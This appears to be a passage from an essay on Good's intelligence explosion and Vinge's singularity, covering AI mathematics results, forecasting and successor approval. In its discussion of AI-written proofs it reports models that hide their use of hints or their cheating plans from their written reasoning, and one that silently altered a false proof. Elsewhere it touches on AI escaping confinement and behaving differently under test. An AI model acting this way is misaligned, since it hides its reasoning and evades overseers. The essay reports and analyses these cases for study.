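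Elo ratings would have given Pelrine, an amateur, almost no chance against KataGo. They assign each player one number, so they cannot represent a cycle in which KataGo beats every professional, professionals beat Pelrine, and Pelrine beats KataGo. Vingean uncertainty depends on confidence in the result, which would have been misplaced here.

The researchers later tested three repairs. Training KataGo on examples of the trap stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games against the repaired version. New attackers still won 81% of games after KataGo had nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and 78% against a version with a different network design. The attackers had a great advantage because they could practise against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. Still, the known weakness was hard to remove even in Go, which has fixed rules and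 a clear winner.

It would be a mistake to rely on finding such weaknesses in a superintelligence. People found this one by using a great deal of computing power against a harmless opponent that they could play as many times as they wanted.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is another finite-time singularity, so the equations must stop describing real water before the speed becomes infinite.

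Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of computing on average.

Some of these results would be major achievements for a human mathematician. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, called matrices, grows roughly as a power of *n*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that the model lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. For tables with a million rows, that would reduce the work about fivefold, although fixed overhead could cancel the gain in practice. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought another result, a partial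 step towards the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a human an instant Fields Medal.

The manuscripts also contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. None of them had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

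About 42% of the main results have such proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 215 still depend on human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. Without them, people cannot tell which kinds of problem it tends to fail on.

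The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any given value stays very close to a known estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof.

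Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, says in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* that AI systems went in one year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find their proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent checking programs accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3.

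Finding a proof is harder than checking one because there are so many possible sequences of steps. Suppose a proof has fifty steps, with ten plausible moves at each. Someone searching blindly might have to try as many as 10⁵⁰ sequences, while someone who already has the proof needs to check only fifty steps. Good mathematicians and good models avoid most of the useless sequences, but they still try many failed ideas that a checker never has to consider.

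Lean also removes the need for judgement when checking a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A mathematician can therefore trust a proof that passes these checks, even if it came from a model that makes many mistakes.

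Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the check on his university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. That rules out the simplest way to cheat, which would be to assume the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the code.

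Checking is much harder without a formal proof. Written proofs leave out steps that the author considers obvious, and the reader has to fill them in. A model can take three hours to write a paper that an expert needs weeks to check, so producing results with a model may be easier than evaluating them. No general theorem guarantees that checking a result is easier than producing it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long it takes to solve certain puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. If the disproof is correct, those solutions are easier to find than most experts thought, though finding them could still be much harder than checking them.

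### Proofs that nobody can yet explain

A machine can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. Alpöge wrote that in the final stages Claude "far outpaced me", and he warned that his own summary of some parts might make no sense. James Maynard of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that he is 98 or 99% certain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard says mathematicians wanted to know why it was true.

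Mathematicians disagree about whether it was right to publish the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book. He added that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Calegari's view makes sense if the code leads to an explanation, but at the time nobody knew how long that would take.

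Readers had similar trouble with OpenAI's papers. Maynard told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved in October, but considered the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Some of this difficulty comes from bad writing, which can make even an easy idea hard to follow.

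Nor does a Lean proof guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. For every *x* of at least −1,

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) ≥ 0

They gave ChatGPT a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, the correct expression equals 1 and the incorrect one equals −1. ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean proof worked might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

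Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where some estimates in the Lean code are weaker than those in the paper. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a reader who understands the paper may still not understand the argument the computer checked.

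Someone also has to check that the computer verified the right statement. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

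Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes such a weak existence result unless it comes with further properties. But the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone. Lean cannot settle this dispute, because Lean can check only whether the theorem follows from the axioms, not how important the theorem is.

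The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis may make the gap in understanding look larger than it is. Someone reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds a line would need about five and a half years without sleep. But Alpöge admitted that the code was full of garbage, and Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team cut it to about 76,000 lines, which would take about 26 eight-hour days to read at the same speed. Most of the original length therefore came from how Claude wrote the proof rather than from the difficulty of the mathematics.

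Rubinstein has also used several AI models to write a guide to the proof for human readers. By 22 November it was 265 pages long, but the argument still relied on thirteen hypotheses that the guide did not prove. This is an early attempt to use AI to teach people something that a machine discovered. It is too soon to say whether it will succeed, and a delay of a few weeks is no evidence of cognitive closure, since people often take years to absorb a difficult human proof.

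Another way to understand a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. For its October results, OpenAI published only abridged summaries of this reasoning, covering ten of the 372 families. Even a model's full reasoning may not reliably explain its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave its plans out of the reasoning and kept cheating. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that the model o3 sometimes used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in strange ways, though readers could still follow most of its reasoning. These models are now more than a year old,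 and reasoning could become harder to read if training rewards only correct answers.

### How well have people predicted AI progress?

Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" suggests that forecasts should fail as superhuman intelligence gets closer. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict how well the best AI systems would do on several tests by the middle of 2022. The results for three of them were:

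| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics but slightly overestimated progress in resisting deliberate attacks, the same kind of problem that makes KataGo vulnerable.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters typically gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. One unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad, but both groups also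 underestimated progress on other AI tests.

Other people have expected too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They were about thirty years too early on chess and even further off on the theorem, unless one counts proofs in which people supplied the main ideas.

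*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster early progress than occurred. It expected AI agents to solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by the middle of that year, but the best published score in August was about 75%. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as expected, a rate at which a year's worth of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. Most of its other predictions were on schedule. The project was grading its own work, though the test scores are public.

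So far, forecasters have often been right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed, sometimes by decades. They could therefore foresee some of what happened. But their forecasts were about test scores and particular achievements, and none covered a period in which superhuman minds were making the important decisions, so they cannot show whether Vinge's wall exists.

None of these systems is a superintelligence in Good's sense, a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. AlphaGo can only play Go. OpenAI's mathematical model failed on most of the problems it received, and Alpöge chose the general approach that led Claude to its proof. People also had unusually good ways to judge these machines, because Go and chess have clear winners and Lean can check a proof. A superintelligence's ideas might be much further from human ones than AlphaZero's, and people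 might have no comparable way to test them. But it might also be a much better teacher than a list of chess moves.

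## How much do Good's and Vinge's claims depend on the gap in understanding?

Good and Vinge both expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Good concluded that machine intelligence would explode, which could happen even if a patient engineer understood every machine involved. Vinge concluded that people could not foresee what would happen after superhuman minds arrived, so his singularity, at least in its 1993 form, depends on the gap in understanding.

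### Good's argument in four lines

Good made his argument in a few sentences, and in 2010 Chalmers reformulated it using three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, roughly a superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
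2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. Every line of his argument also includes the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a ban on the research, and a lack of interest in it. Prinz (2013) explains that the first premise rests on the idea that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. He thinks the most serious problem for the argument is that human life may end before anyone gets that far. Chalmers' proviso covers this case, but it also makes his conclusion weaker than Good's, which uses the word "unquestionably".

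The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Writing or training a program is probably extendible, but having children is not, because parents cannot adjust the process to get a cleverer child.

The third premise contains Good's idea. Chalmers defends it by assuming that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% better than its human designers. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as good as those designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, each machine is still smarter than the last, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the designers. For an explosion, smarter machines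 must be able to design still smarter ones, and the gains must not shrink too quickly.

The argument seems to require a single scale of intelligence, and nobody has one. Chalmers replies that it needs only one ability that helps produce more of itself, such as skill at programming AI systems, and some other abilities that increase with it.

None of the premises depends on people failing to understand the machines. A series of machines that thought exactly as people do, only faster, could satisfy all of them. Conversely, if engineers built one mind that no human ever understood but that could not improve on itself, there would be no explosion. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined a singularity without mentioning human understanding, as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones.

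### "Docile enough to tell us"

The gap matters more for Good's hope that people would benefit. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This assumes the machine could give that advice in words people could use.

The machine might tell people how to control it in two ways. It could give instructions that work without explaining them, as a doctor does for a patient who knows no chemistry. People would then have to trust the machine before they could control it, so the advice could not be their reason for trusting it. Or it could explain why the instructions work, and people could check the explanation. That would be much safer, but it requires understanding that Vinge doubted people would have. Good did not say which he meant, though his word "docile" suggests that he worried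 more about whether the machine would be willing to help than about whether people could understand what it told them.

Vinge quoted Good's passage in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He thought the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison leaves out that people would design the machine, whereas rabbits did not design us. People might be able to choose the machine's goals, and a machine with the goal of helping them could be useful even if it were far more intelligent than they are. Vinge would have needed a further argument that those goals could not last.

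### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the third premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He examines the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that repeatedly improve themselves.

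Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and finds little. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that machines need physical resources that are limited. His fifth reason, which bears most directly on proportionality, is that even huge improvements in hardware have produced much smaller improvements in intelligence.

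Bostrom had assumed nearly the opposite. In his 2014 book, the speed at which a system improves equals the effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom used past progress in hardware and software to suggest that intelligence doubles every eighteen months, so that recalcitrance falls as a system becomes more powerful. Thorstad answers that computing power grew at roughly that rate but intelligence did not, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

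Chalmers' premise does not specify a measure, and whether the returns are proportionate may depend on which one is used. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points to a chess program. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, then add 700 points. By the Elo formula, this multiplies the program's ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by about 56, which is a large gain but far less than a thousandfold. On this measure, at least, Thorstad is right that the returns are less than proportionate.

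Chalmers argues that small differences in ability can have very large effects. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he helped invent the computer, while most people design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this pattern holds at best over one range of ability, and that an explosion requires it to continue far beyond the human level. The example also compares Turing's ability with the usefulness of his invention, whereas the premise concerns the intelligence of the next designer, and no machine of Turing's time was anywhere near as intelligent as he was.

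Others have replied that growth can accelerate even when research yields less and less, so Thorstad's reasons make acceleration harder without ruling it out. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this argument for economic growth. If machines can do all the work, an economy with twice as many machines of every kind produces twice as much. If the extra research also improves technology by just 10%, the economy produces 2.2 times as much, and investors can put the surplus into still more machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes their argument but counters it with evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, a decline that many growth models ignore.

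The reply shows that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, but it only partly addresses Thorstad's question, which was whether the machines themselves would become far more intelligent. The economy Erdil and Besiroglu describe could grow explosively with billions of machines that are each no smarter than a person. Neither argument depends on whether people could understand the result.

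### What Vinge claimed in 1998

In September 1998, under pressure from critics, Vinge gave his most careful statement of what he meant by the singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea because conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen accepted. Good was among those invited but did not contribute.

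In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. Superhuman intelligence appears to be a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Both claims are milder than those in Vinge's 1993 essay, where he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote of rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Here he called extremely fast change only a plausible side effect. He also told several commentators that he did not mean anything would become infinite. When Peter McCluskey suggested replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence", Vinge liked the word because it avoided that misunderstanding, but he worried that it sounded religious.

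Vinge noticed that these commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He admitted having no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he thought the mild version was very credible and found Hanson's view increasingly plausible.

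He then described a superhuman mind that fits the mild version. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be small. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but draw on an enormously more complicated unconscious to make decisions. Such a mind would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it and follow its decisions, but they couldn't say where its best ideas came from, and perhaps the mind couldn't either.

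Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that he found the new wording hard to object to. He thought they still disagreed about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. But Vinge was suggesting that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to see the argument for that.

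Vinge did not supply one. In the mailing-list debate with Finney and colleagues, he wrote that his two claims left the form of the later world entirely open, including whether the change would be fast or slow. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, since the second claim could be false: if superhuman machines explained each discovery as clearly as good textbooks do, progress would be no less understandable than before. But Hanson was right that the claim Vinge could defend was much less dramatic than the one that had made him famous.

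### Where Vinge relies on the gap

Vinge's claim that the singularity differs from earlier revolutions, such as farming and printing, depends on the gap in understanding. People adapted to those revolutions, and given enough time they might adapt again if the next change were only bigger or faster. It would be a different kind of event only if people still could not understand some of it after trying.

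Vinge's critics pointed out that a mind could be beyond human understanding without transforming the world. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Michael Nielsen, then a quantum physicist, noted that people do not dominate bacteria in any way that matters to bacteria, and that superintelligent machines might likewise want something people do not use. Vinge accepted that this was possible, and added that people might not recognise such a creation as an intelligence and could take it for another force of nature.

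Vinge's doubts about control depend less on the gap in understanding than one might expect. His argument against locking up a superhuman machine uses the example of a prisoner who thinks like a person but a million times faster, so it would apply even to a machine whose every thought people could understand. He also considered building rules into the machine's mind, but thought that any rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than a machine without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous kind.

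A gap in understanding makes both problems worse, because people who cannot judge a machine's advice cannot tell whether it would help them or help the machine escape. Chalmers discusses a similar difficulty with keeping AI systems in a sealed virtual world. The systems would be useless to people outside if nothing came out, but they could influence anyone who watched or talked to them. Good's docile machine could not be sealed in this way, because its purpose is to tell people things.

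Vinge relies on the gap most heavily when he declines to forecast. In 1993 he wrote of what would happen a month or a day after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to". Yet he made fairly specific forecasts about the period leading up to it. One involved Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, his joking name for a possible rule that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same small amount. He would bet on this rule and against a singularity if engineers kept designing large systems in the traditional way. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

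That was a good forecast. Neural networks, which learn from examples and are only partly understood by their makers, began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. The forecast also fits Vinge's position, since he claimed only that forecasts would fail after superhuman minds arrived.

### Can people steer towards something they cannot foresee?

Bostrom objected that people who knew nothing about the world after the singularity would have no reason to prefer one route to it over another. This does not refute the strong claim, since people may really be in that position. But it shows that hardly anyone believes the claim consistently, including Vinge. In 1993 he wrote that people would set the initial conditions and could make things happen in less harmful ways. He compared this to triggering an avalanche, where small things matter but "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really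 is". Someone unsure which nudge is right can still look for evidence, which would be pointless if none existed.

Bostrom thought people could forecast the broad outcome from a superintelligence's values, which its makers would probably have chosen. The future might therefore end in one of a few states, each of which best satisfies some value that people are likely to choose. He admitted that such a forecast might tell people very little. Someone who knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter does so, and would still have no idea what the resulting experiences were like. Bostrom thought superhuman minds might be incomprehensible in this sense, but that people could still make useful predictions.

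The tracks depend on the makers giving the machine the values they intended. Bostrom acknowledged this and treated failure as a serious mistake that might happen. If such mistakes are common, there are many more possible tracks, and knowing what the makers wanted helps less.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who took part in the debate, complained that people end inquiry by saying that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might answer a question with "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to analyse the subject. Two months earlier, in *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) had argued that if superintelligences were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing" of the sciences that study minds.

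Vinge conceded the practical point without rebuking anyone. He replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if they arrived gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" for people. In a message to the mailing list, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very rapid change arising from networks of many small processors first. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Human minds enhanced by computers tied for third with a gentle merging of society and its machines.

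The first place on that list is itself a forecast about superhuman minds, so it runs into the conflict that Yudkowsky later identified between the strong event-horizon claim and the strong explosion claim. Vinge could avoid this conflict by giving up absolute unpredictability. He could then say that people can expect a certain result without foreseeing the steps, just as they can expect Deep Blue to win without foreseeing its moves. But he would have to admit that people can predict at least one thing about superhuman minds, which raises the question of what else they can predict.

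### How a machine could approve a smarter successor

The gap also appears within Good's explosion, between each machine and the smarter one it builds. The first machine has to decide to build its successor without being able to predict exactly what the successor will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described the problem in a 2015 paper.

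A machine could try to approve how its successor makes decisions instead of approving each decision. Suppose a cautious machine acts only after proving that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a faster machine that follows the same rule. It does not know what the faster machine will do, but it does know that the faster machine will prove each action safe before taking it. If the first machine could also prove that whatever the faster machine proves is true, it could safely build it.

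A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this last step. Let T be the mathematical system that both machines use, and let □P mean "T can prove P". Löb showed that, for any statement P,

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement P, it could therefore prove that 0 = 1. So if a machine and its successor both use the same consistent system, the machine cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true.

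The machine can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A machine using T₁₀₀ can approve one using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the machine uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀. This resembles the sequence of programs in Good's dispute with Lucas, but in the opposite direction. Each machine may be faster than the one before it, but it can prove less, which is a bad basis for an intelligence explosion.

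Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained this obstacle in 2013, and researchers have since found partial ways around it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them, and that comes to rely on its own later estimates. But it needs an impractical amount of computing, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It is also hard to define formally what the first machine should check, because "safe" has to cover actions the first machine has not considered, in situations its successor may create.

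Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for a machine that requires proof about its successor. Teachers educate students who will surpass them, and AI companies release models after testing them, although neither can prove what will happen. But tests are weaker evidence when the successor is smarter than the tester, because it may meet situations the tester did not foresee or behave differently when it notices a test.

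So the gap could slow an explosion. A machine that cared about its goals and could not be confident that its successor would share them would have a reason not to build one. Chalmers' proviso allows for this case, and he concluded that the main obstacles to a singularity are likely to involve motivation rather than capacity. A machine that was careless, or did not mind what its successor wanted, would go ahead. The explosion would then continue without any human or machine having approved it with good reason.

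### A wall or a horizon?

Vinge's opaque wall is fixed, while Lorrey's horizon recedes as people become more intelligent. Lorrey expected it to recede faster for some people than for others. He thought that some people in remote tribes already found internet civilisation superhumanly incomprehensible, and that many civilisations within each nation would one day be incomprehensible to one another. He called this the generation gap "in the extreme". His claim that nobody ever reaches the singularity therefore applies only to people who keep up, and anyone who fell far enough behind would face something much like Vinge's wall.

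Vinge replied that "horizon" is the wrong word for a change as large as an embryo's growth into a child, though he saw an advantage in its implication that change continues. He makes the same argument at greater length in his 1993 essay. A mind that never grew could not live forever, he wrote, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. A mind that did grow would eventually look back at its original self and might feel little fellowship with it. If so, Lorrey's traveller would have to become someone else to reach the horizon.

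Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since used the idea of a moving horizon. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that people living through the change would find it manageable because wonders quickly become routine. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve.

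This is exactly true of exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year its value ten years ahead is about a thousand times the present one, and its value ten years ago is about a thousandth, so no point on the curve is special. It is not true of hyperbolic growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last, and an observer with good records would notice. Altman also wrote that if AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. In that case the curve would steepen, and people's past experience would be a poor guide to whether they could get used to the new pace.

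The dispute also affects how much people would gain by slowing AI development. If the horizon moves as people learn, slowing down would give them more time to study each system before the next one arrived. It would help less against a wall of the kind Vinge described in 1993, because extra time would not make a system understandable if the difficulty lay in the human mind. Even then, people could use the time to decide whether to continue development.
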